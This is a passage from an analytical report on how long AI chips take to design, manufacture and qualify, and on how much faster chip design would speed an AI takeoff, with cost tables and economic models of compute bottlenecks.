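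Suppose a developer has 100 megawatts available and nothing running on it. It can install a weaker chip today or wait some months for one that does more work on the same power. If the better chip does k times as much work and arrives m months later, the total work from the two becomes equal after

k × m / (k − 1) months

from today. The table gives this break-even point in months. Waiting is better only if the chips will run beyond it.

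| Better chip's work per megawatt | 3-month wait | 6-month wait | 12-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| 2 times | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 5.4 times | 4 | 7 | 15 |

The first row matches the improvement between Jalapeño's first and second steppings, and the last matches the difference between Nvidia's first Blackwell racks and Rubin. A developer might get the gain in the first row by spending a few more months refining the design. The gain in the last row took a new generation of chips, including a new manufacturing process and new memory.

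If only the work done in the next 18 months mattered, as in the short takeoff scenario described earlier, a six-month wait would be worthwhile for a doubling of work per megawatt but not for a 25% gain. If early work is worth more than later work, the gain has to be larger. When the value of work halves every six months, a chip that is six months late has to do twice as much per megawatt, however long it runs, and one that is a year late has to do four times as much. A new generation can still improve by that much, so even a developer in a great hurry might wait a year for Rubins instead of filling its data centre with Blackwells.

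The example assumes that the power would otherwise sit idle. If the developer could fill the site with chips already on sale, its own chip would also have to meet the minimum quality discussed earlier. A rough chip that did only 80% of the work of a Blackwell would reduce a full site's output from the first day.

Tokens per megawatt can also be misleading because it leaves out how long users wait. The B300 used about a third as much energy per token with 16 users as with one, but each user waited three times as long for each token. Manohararajah and Thangarasa multiply energy by waiting time, and find that this product hardly differs between one user and 16. A developer that uses AI agents for its own research may care a great deal about the wait, since each agent has to finish one step before starting the next.

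### Which condition decides

The answer depends most on what is scarce. If power is the limit, a developer should avoid an inefficient chip, even if it comes early, unless the power would otherwise go unused. If wafers on the most advanced process are the limit, the developer can add to its total computing power by making an extra chip on an older process, provided it has the electricity. But it should not use advanced wafers for a rough design, because the same wafers could make better chips a few months later. Small dies would help when wafers are scarce, since more of each wafer would work.

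The scarcity of memory may favour a simpler chip. In June 2026 AMD (2026) called memory "a critical constraint" for data centres. A chip that keeps the whole model on its own silicon, as the HC1 does, doesn't need stacked memory, which is scarce. Taalas also says the HC1 uses a tenth of the power of software-based alternatives for the same work, so a simple chip doesn't have to be wasteful. But Taalas and Exstill gain efficiency by giving up flexibility, which is practical only if a developer's models stay the same for long enough.

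The longer a chip stays in use, the more power an inefficient design wastes. A developer that can replace its racks cheaply could run the weaker chip for six months, then switch when something better arrives. It would lose what it paid for the first chips and the time the site is shut for the exchange, which a rich developer in a race would probably accept. But if construction crews or new chips were also scarce, it might be stuck with its first choice for years.

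How far to specialise depends mostly on how fast models change. If each model stays in use for several years, changing two metal layers is a good way to get an efficient chip quickly. If a new architecture arrives every few months, even Frozen v2 could be out of date before Google installs it, and a chip that can run any model would be worth its extra energy and design work. Jalapeño is a compromise, limited to inference but general enough to run other companies' models.

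While power is short and models change often, a developer in a hurry would most likely build a large chip made of many identical cores, with reused parts around them and a second stepping already planned. A race might push developers towards small dies or chips designed around a fixed model if wafers became scarcer than power, or if progress in model design slowed while competition to run the models stayed intense.

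## Which delays would remain however fast design became?

Turning a finished design into working hardware still takes about a year. Nvidia needed about ten months from Rubin's tape-out to its first shipments, and OpenAI plans on about 13 months from Jalapeño's tape-out to first deployment. Part of that time is physical processing that nobody knows how to skip. Much of the rest goes to waiting in line, or to precautions that a developer in a race could choose to drop.

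### Masks

A modern chip needs dozens of masks, at least one for each layer of the circuit. A mask shop converts the design file into instructions for a machine that draws the pattern with electron beams, then inspects the result. *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, a 2017 article in Semiconductor Engineering, cites a survey of mask makers in which producing and shipping a mask took an average of 7.3 days for a 28-nanometre process and 12.8 days for a 16- or 20-nanometre one. The makers expected 9.5 days at 10 and 7 nanometres.

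Drawing the pattern takes only a small part of the time needed to make a mask. A newer machine with 262,144 beams took 10 hours to draw a mask that took older machines 30, and more complicated patterns don't slow it down. The remaining days are spent preparing data, inspecting and waiting. A mask shop can also make several masks at once, and the fab can start as soon as it has those for the first layers. Masks therefore probably delay the first wafers by one or two weeks, and paying for priority might save a few days.

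### Months in the fab

For each layer, the fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, exposes it through a mask, etches the pattern, strips off the film and adds new material. Because this cycle repeats, engineers measure a fab's speed in days per mask layer. EmbeddedRelated, an engineering website, compares published figures and estimates one to two days per layer, probably closer to two.

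The number of layers has grown as processes have advanced. Semiconductor Engineering gives 40 to 50 at 28 nanometres, 60 at 14 and 10, and 80 to 85 at 7. At 1.5 days each, 80 layers take 120 days. The Japanese chip manufacturer Rapidus also gives 120 days as typical for a 2-nanometre process. Rapidus markets itself on speed, so it has a reason to make other fabs look slow, but its figure falls within the 14 to 20 weeks (98 to 140 days) that Yinug gives for advanced processes in *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage*, written for the American industry's trade association in 2021.

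Fabs have used their own productivity gains much as chip designers used theirs. Robert Leachman, who studies fabs at the University of California, Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that factories and their machines had become much better, yet "it takes much longer to make chips". Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography was supposed to shorten production, because one exposure can replace several from older machines. An executive at ASML, which makes the machines, expected it to save at least a month at 7 nanometres. But fabs then used EUV for more layers. A chart in *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ishimaru, 2024), a talk by a Rapidus executive, shows 6.5 times as many EUV masks at 3 nanometres as at 7.

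A wafer spends most of its time in the fab waiting. In *Durations of process steps?*, a forum thread started by jms_embedded, one contributor says the average trip through a fab takes 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as it would if the fab were empty. By that ratio, a 120-day trip would include 34 to 48 days of processing and 72 to 86 days of waiting.

Fabs accept the waiting because their machines are expensive and they want to keep them busy. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the time a job spends at a machine is

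time at the machine = processing time ÷ (1 − share of the time the machine is busy)

When a machine is busy 80% of the time, each job takes five times its processing time, including the wait. At 60% it takes 2.5 times, so jobs get through twice as fast, but the fab produces a quarter less. Real fabs do better than these figures because they have many machines of each kind and can plan ahead, but they face the same trade-off. Most of the waiting therefore depends on how busy the fab chooses to keep its machines. A developer that needs a large number of chips wouldn't want every wafer to go faster if that meant getting fewer of them.

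A developer can pay to have a few wafers made faster. Fabs sell priority for "hot lots", groups of usually 25 wafers that jump the queues. At the highest priority level, according to INFICON's *New Metric*, operators often hold machines idle so that the lot never waits. One engineer in the forum thread *Durations of process steps?* paid TSMC an extra $2.5 million to get a 5-nanometre chip ten days sooner, but the wafers still took around two months. According to the same thread, each production line has only a few such slots a month, and hot lots slow down every other lot.

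The price of priority would hardly matter in a race. If a chip's value halves every six months, a ten-day delay reduces its value by about 3.7%, so paying $2.5 million to avoid the delay makes sense for any chip worth more than about $67 million. But that payment speeds up only 25 or 50 wafers, which is enough for samples. Most production wafers have to move at the normal speed, because giving every lot priority would speed up none of them.

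### Packaging and bring-up

After the fab finishes the wafers, a packaging plant cuts them into dies and, for an AI chip, usually mounts each one beside stacks of memory. Yinug gives a general industry figure of up to six weeks for assembly, packaging and testing, but a package with stacked memory has more steps than most. EmbeddedRelated quotes a maker of small, simple chips that could turn finished dies into products in three weeks or less.

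Most of the steps take hours or days, so a priority customer could probably save a few weeks here. Memory is harder to speed up because it comes from other companies' fabs and takes months to make, so a developer has to order it long before its own design is finished. EmbeddedRelated points out that customers without a reservation may also wait a long time for a fab to start on their wafers, and published cycle times don't include that wait.

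Bring-up depends more on engineers' work than on physical processes, so AI could shorten it more than any other stage after tape-out. OpenAI had three models running well on Jalapeño within about two months of getting chips. Engineers can do much of this work before tape-out, as Nvidia did with its emulator. In *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected*, Chen (2026), an architect at the AI chip company Tenstorrent, writes that design problems that used to take weeks or even a full quarter now often take days, but gives no measurements. Faster diagnosis helps less when the fault is in the silicon and software can't work around it, because the corrected chip has to go back through the fab.

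### How long must a chip prove itself?

Qualification has the clearest fixed duration of any stage. In the industry's usual test, which follows a JEDEC standard, engineers keep 77 chips from each of three production lots powered on at 125 °C or hotter for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If none of the 231 chips fails, the engineers can be 90% confident that fewer than 1% of all the chips would fail in the same test.

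Heat speeds up many of the chemical and physical changes that wear chips out. Engineers estimate by how much with the Arrhenius equation, in which E is the energy needed to set off the change, k is Boltzmann's constant and the temperatures are in kelvin:

ageing speed-up = e^((E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test))

With the commonly assumed activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip at 125 °C ages about 78 times as fast as one at 55 °C, so a 1,000-hour test at 125 °C represents nearly nine years of use. But AI chips often run hotter than 55 °C. A chip at 125 °C ages only about ten times as fast as one at 85 °C, so the test represents little more than a year of use at that temperature. Engineers also raise the voltage to speed up ageing further.

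A developer that expected to replace its chips after 18 months could accept a shorter test, but the time saved would depend on how hot the chips run. Reproducing 18 months of ageing at the test temperature would take only a week for chips that run at 55 °C, but nearly 1,350 hours, without extra voltage, for chips that run at 85 °C. Testing at 150 °C would cut a 1,000-hour test to about 300 hours, but it could cause failures that would never happen in normal use, and stacked memory may not survive it.

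The more practical shortcut is to put chips into service while the test is still running. A company that sells chips this early risks a recall, like the one General Electric faced over its refrigerators, but a developer using its own chips can monitor them in its racks and replace those that fail. The danger is that a fault could appear in all of them at once after a few months, leaving the developer without replacements.

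### Ordering before the results are in

Developers can save the most time by ordering production wafers before they have tested samples. A cautious developer makes and tests samples first, so it waits for the fab twice. A hurried one orders its production wafers at tape-out and sends a priority lot ahead for testing. The table uses the durations above, with ten days for masks and 60 for bring-up. The bring-up figure is a guess based on Jalapeño.

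| Step | Test first, then order (days) | Order at tape-out (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Masks | 10 | 10 |
| Sample wafers | 120 | at the same time |
| Packaging and testing samples | 42 | at the same time |
| Bring-up | 60 | at the same time |
| Production wafers | 120 | 120 |
| Packaging and testing production chips | 42 | 42 |
| Total | 394 (13 months) | 172 (5.7 months) |

In the hurried version, engineers get packaged samples after about 112 days, from a priority lot that spends two months in the fab. They then have 60 days for bring-up before the production chips are ready. Even the 1,000-hour test would finish in time, at about day 154. So more than half of the 13 months comes from waiting to see a working chip before ordering production chips.

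Designing a leading-edge chip costs several times as much as the wafers the developer would be gambling. A wafer holds around 60 reticle-sized dies. If half of them work, the 80,000 or so chips for 100 megawatts of Jalapeño systems need about 2,700 wafers. Futurum Group's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* puts advanced wafers at $20,000 to $30,000 each, so the developer would be betting $53 million to $80 million, plus the memory if it packages the chips before it knows they work. The wafers may be harder to replace than the money. An older SemiAnalysis estimate gives a fab with ten EUV machines about 15,000 wafers a month on TSMC's first 3-nanometre process, so the order would take nearly a fifth of a month's output.

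Ramp-up can still cause delay, because the first wafers of a new chip usually contain many faulty dies. Yinug allows around 24 weeks to raise yields and volumes. Futurum Group says that fabs once reached commercial yield three to six months after tape-out, but now take about a year on advanced processes because dies are larger and the wiring is more complex. Engineers spend some of that time learning, by changing a process step and waiting for the result. If each test needed a full 120-day trip through the fab, they could run three in sequence each year. Fabs learn faster than that by staggering lots and inspecting wafers along the way.

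A developer in a race can avoid some of the ramp-up by accepting low yields and buying more wafers, if it can get them. It can also choose a process that the fab has already mostly learned to run by making another company's chips.

### When the first version doesn't work

The early order helps only if the first version is good enough to use. For years, about 30 to 33% of chip projects succeeded the first time, according to Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*, published on Siemens' training site. The latest survey by Siemens and Wilson Research found that 5% did. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* reports 320 participants from custom chip projects, so 5% is about 16 people. Sampling error means the true share could be anywhere from about 3 to 8%, but it can't explain the fall from 14% two years earlier.

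CPU, GPU and AI accelerator projects are heavily represented in the survey, so 5% may be too low for ordinary chips but is probably closer to the truth for the chips that matter here. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* found the decline especially pronounced among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, as several AI developers are doing.

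A full new stepping repeats mask making, fabrication and packaging. With the durations above, that takes 172 days, or 5.7 months, plus the time to find and fix the fault. This is consistent with Jalapeño's first chips and the MOSAIX prototype, which both took about six months to arrive.

The wait is shorter if the fault can be fixed in the wiring alone. The fab builds the transistors first and the metal wiring on top, so it can set some wafers aside before adding the wiring and finish them later with corrected masks. EmbeddedRelated describes a company that kept a stock of such wafers and could complete them as different products in as little as five weeks. A leading-edge chip has more wiring. An Intel 14-nanometre process had 13 metal layers, each needing at least two masks, which makes 26 to 52 days in the fab at one to two days per mask. With masks and packaging, a wiring-only stepping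 would take about two and a half to three and a half months.

If a developer tapes out a month early by cutting verification, it saves that month but raises the chance of a repeat, which adds 5.7 months. The shortcut saves time on average only if it raises that chance by less than about 18 percentage points. For faults in the wiring alone, the limit is roughly 30 to 40 points.

The same arithmetic suggests that AI tools would be better used to check designs than to produce them faster. If 95% of first versions need one full repeat, and AI-assisted checking cuts this to 50%, the average project would finish about 2.6 months sooner, as much as it would save by cutting design time from 4.3 months to 1.7. A project that needs several repeats would save more.

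However, a first version that isn't good enough for production is often still useful. Some run well enough for a developer to use in its own data centres, and needing a new version lengthens time-to-capability only if the first can't do the job.

### Rapidus and single-wafer processing

Rapidus, founded in 2022, has built its business around making chips faster. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that the company promises to cut the time wafers spend in the fab from the typical 120 days to 50, and to 15 for urgent lots. Ordinary fabs process some steps in batches, so the first lot to reach a furnace may have to wait for others to be heated with it. Rapidus puts one wafer at a time through every step. Engineers can then also measure each wafer and adjust the machine before the next, which should improve yields sooner. Futurum Group reports that Rapidus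 wants to return to a ramp-up of three to six months.

The promise of 50 days appears to rest on old calculations. Ishimaru's slides show a simulation in which single-wafer processing cuts the time in the fab by 40%, or by 60% if lots also shrink from 25 wafers to 13. Going from 120 days to 50 is a cut of 58%. The slides credit the simulation to a 2000 conference paper by A. Koike, who is probably the Atsuyoshi Koike now running Rapidus.

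The 15-day promise is harder to believe. For a chip with 80 layers, it allows four and a half hours per layer. In a related forum thread, jms_embedded estimates that existing fabs take 5 to 16 hours of actual processing per layer. That includes time a wafer spends waiting for the rest of its lot, so a fab that moves wafers one at a time might get below that range, but it would have to eliminate nearly all the waiting.

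The approach has drawbacks. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* points out that some machines process fewer wafers this way, which raises costs and could even lengthen the time in the fab. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2023) also sets a target of halving cycle times and notes that many steps already handle one wafer at a time, but it expresses doubt that fabs will ever adopt single-wafer lots on a large scale.

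Rapidus has so far shown much less than a product. It put its first lot into the fab on 16 June 2025 and had working transistors 24 days later, on 10 July, according to Converge Digest's *Hot Chips 2025* (2025), but a test transistor needs far fewer layers than a complete chip. Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, reported in November that the company was struggling to turn those transistors into SRAM, the fast memory that fills much of an AI chip. This puts the planned 2027 start of mass production at risk. DonanımHaber's *Beklenen oldu, Japonya'nın 2 nm çip üretim planı ertelendi*, a Turkish news report, says Rapidus has already postponed it to at least 2028.

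### Terafab and one building for everything

Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX are planning a larger project, Terafab. Musk plans to make a mask, make the chip, test it and make another mask in a single building, and expects this to give "an incredibly fast recursive loop for improving chip design" (Zuhair, *Elon Musk Unveils TeraFab, the Next Step Towards a “Galactic Civilization”*). This is close to the chip technology loop described at the beginning, with a factory designed around it.

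Terafab is still under construction. Musk gave no timeline when he presented it in March 2026 (Carlson and Grush, 2026, *Musk says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI chip project to kick off in Texas*). By late September, builders had poured concrete foundations in Texas, according to Jin (2026, *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab*). In October, Musk set a target of volume production by the third quarter of 2028, but put "big error bars" on it (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk*).

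Putting everything in one building would save the days that masks, wafers and dies spend travelling between companies, and some of the waiting at each company. It wouldn't shorten the 34 to 48 days of processing. To make the loop really fast, Terafab would have to keep a line for experiments nearly empty, so that wafers never queue. The ASML executive quoted in Semiconductor Engineering says a fab with very little work can run at raw processing speed. With a few days for masks and about three weeks for packaging, one pass through the loop would then take two to two and a half months. Any fab owner could keep a line nearly empty today by giving up output, and a rich developer might persuade one to.

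### The limit on any speed-up

The illustration of when hurrying is worthwhile gave design times of 17.3 months for a patient developer, 4.3 for a hurried one, and 1.7 for one with tenfold productivity and a fixed quality target. The table adds either 12 or six months to each for the time after tape-out. Twelve months is roughly what a cautious developer needs now, and six is roughly what a developer could manage by ordering production wafers early.

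| Design time (months) | Total with 12 months after tape-out | Total with 6 months after tape-out |
|---|---|---|
| 17.3 | 29.3 | 23.3 |
| 4.3 | 16.3 | 10.3 |
| 1.7 | 13.7 | 7.7 |

A tenfold cut in design time, from 17.3 months to 1.7, makes the whole project only 2.1 times as fast with 12 months after tape-out, and three times as fast with six. Computer engineers know this effect as Amdahl's law. If design takes D months and the later stages take F months, then making design s times as fast speeds up the project by

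(D + F) ÷ (D/s + F)

The project's speedup stays below 1 + D/F however large s becomes. For the patient developer's project, that limit is 2.4 if 12 months of work remain after tape-out and 3.9 if six months remain. Ishimaru says that a dedicated chip now takes about three years from concept to shipment. If one of those years comes after tape-out, instant design would make the project at most three times as fast.

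Once design takes little time, the remaining gains are in the later stages. For a developer that designs in 1.7 months and then waits 12 months, another tenfold rise in productivity would save about a month and a half, while ordering wafers before testing would save about six months.

Early ordering also limits the delay when a chip fails. If the first version in the 7.7-month project is useless, a full repeat adds 5.7 months. The hurried developer loses the first batch of wafers but finishes in 13.4 months, slightly less than the cautious developer takes when everything works the first time. The cautious developer needs more than 19 months if its first version fails.

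Chen predicts that many chip projects will shrink to six to nine months. If that includes manufacturing, which takes 172 days even by the hurried route, it leaves between a week and a half and a little over three months for design. A team could meet that schedule only if it ordered early, its first version worked and it had already reserved a place in the fab. Chen also expects production constraints to become visible "much sooner" as design speeds up, and lists reliable manufacturing capacity among the things that will decide which chip companies win.

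## How much would faster chip design speed up an AI takeoff?

Faster chip design would probably speed up a takeoff much less than it speeds up a chip project. AI progress comes from software as well as hardware, and better software can be in use within months because it doesn't have to be manufactured. Chip design would matter most if a shortage of computing power slowed software progress, and researchers disagree about whether that would happen.

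Forethought compares its three feedback loops by how long each takes to produce gains. In the software loop, the main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months. Smaller improvements to an existing model, such as fine-tuning, take much less time. In the chip technology loop, factories need months to adopt a new technology and then many months to make a stock of chips. In the third loop, where AI and robots build the chip factories, each new factory takes years.

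Chip design is one of the quicker parts of the second loop. A fab can often start making a new chip design without delay, because it doesn't need new equipment. With an improved lithography machine, ASML has to build it and a fab has to install it before anyone benefits. But chips with a new design still take six to 12 months to manufacture.

A feedback loop keeps accelerating if doubling the research effort more than doubles the result, because each round of progress then makes the next one faster. Forethought estimates that each doubling of cognitive effort yields about 1.2 doublings of software efficiency, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. For hardware, it estimates from the historical record that each doubling of all research inputs yielded about five doublings of computing power per dollar. The hardware gain would be smaller if only cognitive effort doubled, or if chips were approaching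 physical limits.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance it accelerates alone | Chance with the loops above it | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months | 50% | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months | 65% | 75% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years | 80% | 90% | 100,000-fold on Earth |

The percentages are rough judgements that leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict. The last column is Forethought's estimate of how far each loop could raise effective computing power before reaching physical limits, and it is at least as uncertain as the percentages.

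By these figures, hardware research has higher returns, but software research produces gains sooner. A developer would therefore have good reason to put a lot of effort into chips if it had no deadline, but less reason if it were in a race.

### What a race does to the order of work

Under the earlier formula, where value falls at a steady rate, a finished chip design that needs 12 more months keeps 71% of its value if value halves every two years, but only 25% if it halves every six months. The table applies the same formula to other kinds of work, assuming three years for a factory.

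| Work | Delay before it pays back | Value kept, halving every 24 months | Value kept, halving every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 3 months | 92% | 71% |
| Chip, wafers ordered at tape-out | 6 months | 84% | 50% |
| Chip, tested before ordering | 12 months | 71% | 25% |
| New factory | 36 months | 35% | 2% |

Suppose a group of AI agents could spend a week on either a software improvement or a chip improvement, and the chip would go through testing before production. The chip improvement is the better choice for the patient developer if it is worth at least 1.3 times as much as the software improvement, and for the hurried developer if it is worth at least 2.8 times as much. Strong race pressure could therefore both cut the time that developers spend on each chip and move effort out of chip design. This fits Forethought's expectation that an actor in a hurry would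 start with whatever brings gains soonest. Forethought also expects such an actor to try to shorten the delays, for example by inventing quicker ways to build fabs.

Effort can move between chip design and AI research only if both use the same resources. Human chip designers can't easily become AI researchers. Money is unlikely to be the limit either, since a leading-edge chip costs somewhat more than $400 million to design and OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026. AI labour is easier to move, because the same models can do both jobs, as OpenAI's did. Each agent designing circuits means one fewer working on software only if the developer lacks the computing power to run all the AI researchers it could use.

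The delays also limit how many times each loop can repeat. In the 18-month takeoff described earlier, a developer could train six models in succession, each helping to develop the next. It could not finish a new chip in that time at the patient developer's old pace, but it could finish one with tenfold productivity and a fixed quality target. If it also ordered production wafers at tape-out, it could finish two in succession, though the second would arrive with less than three months of the takeoff left.

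These delays might shrink. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), a rough research note, suggests that a large, rapid software explosion could reduce the time it takes to make chips. But to cut the time wafers spend waiting, chipmakers have to add machines or reduce output, and better ideas alone may not help much with either.

The note also reports guesses by people interviewed about AI and chip design. They thought an AI designer that thinks 100 times as fast as a human might raise computing power per dollar by 1.5 to 4 times in a year, which would make hardware progress two to four times as fast. A "perfect" GPU design might bring a gain of 10 to 100 times or more. If that took two years, hardware would progress four to 14 times as fast. The corresponding guesses for automating software research run from two to 20 times. The interviewees described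 the gain as a better chip after a fixed time, and nobody seems to have asked them how much sooner the same chip could arrive.

### The argument that chips hold AI back

Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini think that chip design is the bottleneck for AI progress. At Google they led AlphaChip, a system that learned by trial and error where to place a chip's components, and Google used it in four generations of TPUs. In 2025 they founded Ricursive Intelligence to automate the rest of the design process. At the launch, Goldie said that the multi-year design process "is holding back the field" (Ricursive Intelligence, 2025). When the company announced $300 million of new funding in January 2026, she said, "The pace of AI progress is dictated by hardware" (Ricursive Intelligence, 2026).

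Ricursive's founders make the argument at most length in *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, a podcast by Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors. They say that neural networks existed for decades but worked well only once chips were powerful enough, and that more computing power still makes models more capable. Today's GPUs descend from graphics chips, so hardware designed together with the models should do more useful work. But chip design takes so long that AI methods change before the chip is ready, so engineers can't really develop the two together. Peddie, in *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*, quotes Goldie as calling this mismatch a "deadlock". Goldie says that design now takes two to three years and that Ricursive's approach cuts it "from years to weeks".

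The argument is strongest for chips that fit one model closely. Google's Frozen v2 is meant to give a six- to tenfold gain in tokens per unit of power. If a new chip took weeks to design, a developer could make one for each important model and get a gain of that size every time. Slow design would then deprive AI developers of a whole class of efficient chips, which is a much bigger loss than a few months' delay on an ordinary chip.

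However, "weeks" refers only to design time. Manufacturing would still take a year, so cutting design from two or three years to one month would make the whole project only about three to four times as fast. A lab could train four new models in succession during those 13 months, so the chip would still arrive late for the model its designers had in mind. Taalas's two-month cycle comes closer to Goldie's vision, but it depends as much on changing only the wiring as on quick design.

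Designing some kinds of chip in weeks is already plausible. Architect Labs announced in August 2026 that its AI system had designed and verified an AI accelerator called Redwood in under two weeks, from a specification by two human architects. But Redwood runs on an FPGA, so the design has not yet had to go through a fab. The announcement is a press release, and it gives little indication of how long a reticle-sized chip would take to design.

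Goldie and Mirhoseini also have a financial interest in the answer. They plan to sell their technology first to chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD and later to companies that have no design team, and Nvidia's venture arm is one of their investors. Their work at Google gives them more direct experience than most people who write about the subject, but it also suggests that faster tools don't necessarily lead to earlier chips. Goldie recalls that TPU engineers took personal responsibility for each layout, so they would choose an AI-generated one only if it beat theirs on every measure. AlphaChip cut placement from months to hours, but when she describes its growing success, she mentions its use on more of each chip and its wider margins over human layouts, not earlier tape-outs.

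Ricursive Intelligence's own language model is an example of how much a developer can gain without a new chip. The company's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* reports that changes to the training recipe gave similar performance on code with up to 16 times less computing power than the openly published recipe Ricursive started from. The engineers chose an architecture that suited Nvidia's existing hardware. Ricursive puts the whole development cost at $32 million, less than a tenth of the cost of designing a leading-edge chip.

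The 16-fold gain was measured on one code prediction metric using small test models, and part of it came from training on more code. Leading labs had probably already found some of the same improvements. Even so, the gain is several times larger than the interviewees expected from a year of very fast chip design, and none of it required waiting for a fab to make new chips.

### If software runs short of computing power

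Software research uses chips to train new models, run experiments, and run the AI systems that do the research. If a shortage of chips for any of these became the bottleneck, algorithms would improve more slowly however many AI researchers were available, and the pace would depend on new hardware.

Most of the debate is about experiments. A large number of AI researchers might get by with few experiments by choosing them carefully or running them at small scale. Or they might have thousands of ideas and be unable to test most of them. Economists describe these possibilities with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a firm increases its compute per worker when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. If it is above one, labour and compute can largely replace each other, but if it is below one, a shortage of either limits output.

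Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this idea in a model of software progress:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the computing power for research and L is research labour, including AI researchers. F combines the two inputs, θ is a scaling factor, and λ allows for duplicated effort. φ measures how past progress affects the next improvement. If labour can replace compute, software alone can drive an explosion when φ + λ is greater than one, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If it can't, φ alone has to exceed one. In that case human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which they find fairly implausible.

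The gain in research output depends heavily on the elasticity. Suppose labour and compute start with equal weight in F, and AI then multiplies research labour by 1,000 while compute for experiments stays the same. Research output rises about 330-fold with an elasticity of 2.58, not quite twofold with 0.5, and not at all with zero. Doubling the compute for experiments as well would raise output by only about 1% more with an elasticity of 2.58, although new chips could also help by running more AI researchers. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would nearly double output again.

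Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the firms used much more of it per employee, which gives an elasticity of 2.58. But models also grew, so an experiment at close to full scale became more expensive. When they instead count the near-frontier experiments a firm can afford, the estimate falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that more researchers are no use without more experiments.

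Both estimates rest on weak data. The headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff. Whitfill and Wu also assume that every firm in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went into final training runs, which would mean that experiments used far more compute than those runs. The two figures probably define training differently. An error in the ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

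Whitfill and Wu don't choose between their models. They have better data for the first, but if that model were correct, the size of the firms' training runs shouldn't affect the result, and in fact it has an enormous effect. This gives some reason to take the compute bottleneck seriously, at least for discoveries that researchers can only confirm at large scale.

In later work, Cunningham and colleagues call the earlier findings inconclusive and list human labour, data and compute (for experiments, training and running AI researchers) as possible bottlenecks. By their rough calculation, AI progress could now keep accelerating with no increase in chips or human researchers only if each one-point rise in a general index of model capability made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and say that it has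 been increasing. On that estimate, a takeoff would still need more hardware for now, although it might not for much longer.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it does with each unit of compute. Progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips only if both improve fast enough, which means returns above one. He estimates returns of 3.45 for the first and 1.07 for the second. The second estimate is barely high enough, and its range is 0.45 to 2.52. Progress accelerates in 49% of his simulations, but he says this figure is not a probability. He considers only the compute that runs AI researchers, so a shortage of compute for experiments would make an intelligence explosion less likely than his simulations suggest.

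His model also gives a way to compare chips with software. He estimates that the research AI can do with a given amount of compute grows about 2.5-fold a year. Doubling the number of chips that run AI researchers is therefore worth about nine months of that progress. If the returns to efficiency, r, fall below one while AI keeps taking over tasks fast enough, software can't accelerate by itself. In that case his equations imply that AI research labour eventually grows at

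growth rate of the chip stock's computing power ÷ (1 − r)

Each percentage point of growth in computing power leads to two points of growth in AI research labour if r is 0.5, and ten if r is 0.9. New hardware would therefore greatly speed up a takeoff in which software progress almost sustains itself. If r is well above the threshold at which software progress sustains itself, the takeoff could continue for some time without new hardware.

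### New chips join a large stock

Even when computing power limits AI progress, a better chip design raises the total supply gradually, because most of the chips in use are older. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 chip makers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100s. That total tripled in 2025, and new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024.

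Suppose new installations grow 2.7-fold again the next year, to about 36 million H100-equivalents, or three million a month. Suppose also that at the start of the year, a new design appears that does twice as much work as the chip it replaces, and fabs make it in the same numbers. The table shows how much it would add to the world's total computing power, compared with keeping the old design.

| Months after the new design arrives | If it replaces all new chips | If it replaces a fifth of new chips |
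|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 6% |
| 6 | 47% | 9% |
| 12 | 64% | 13% |

The example favors the new design because it assumes full production from the first month, whereas OpenAI expects most of its Jalapeño volume about two years after tape-out. It also ignores installation, which Epoch AI assumes takes one or two quarters after sale. If the industry stopped growing, old chips would provide most of the computing power for much longer. By contrast, software that halved the computing power needed for a task would double how much of that task the whole stock of chips could do as soon as their owners installed it.

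At first, a single developer's chip makes even less difference to that developer's total capacity. OpenAI's next goal is 100 megawatts of Jalapeño systems, about 5% of the 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity it had at the end of 2025. The same 100 megawatts would be less than 1% of its capacity at the end of 2027 if it has the 12 gigawatts that Epoch AI uses to illustrate its forecast.

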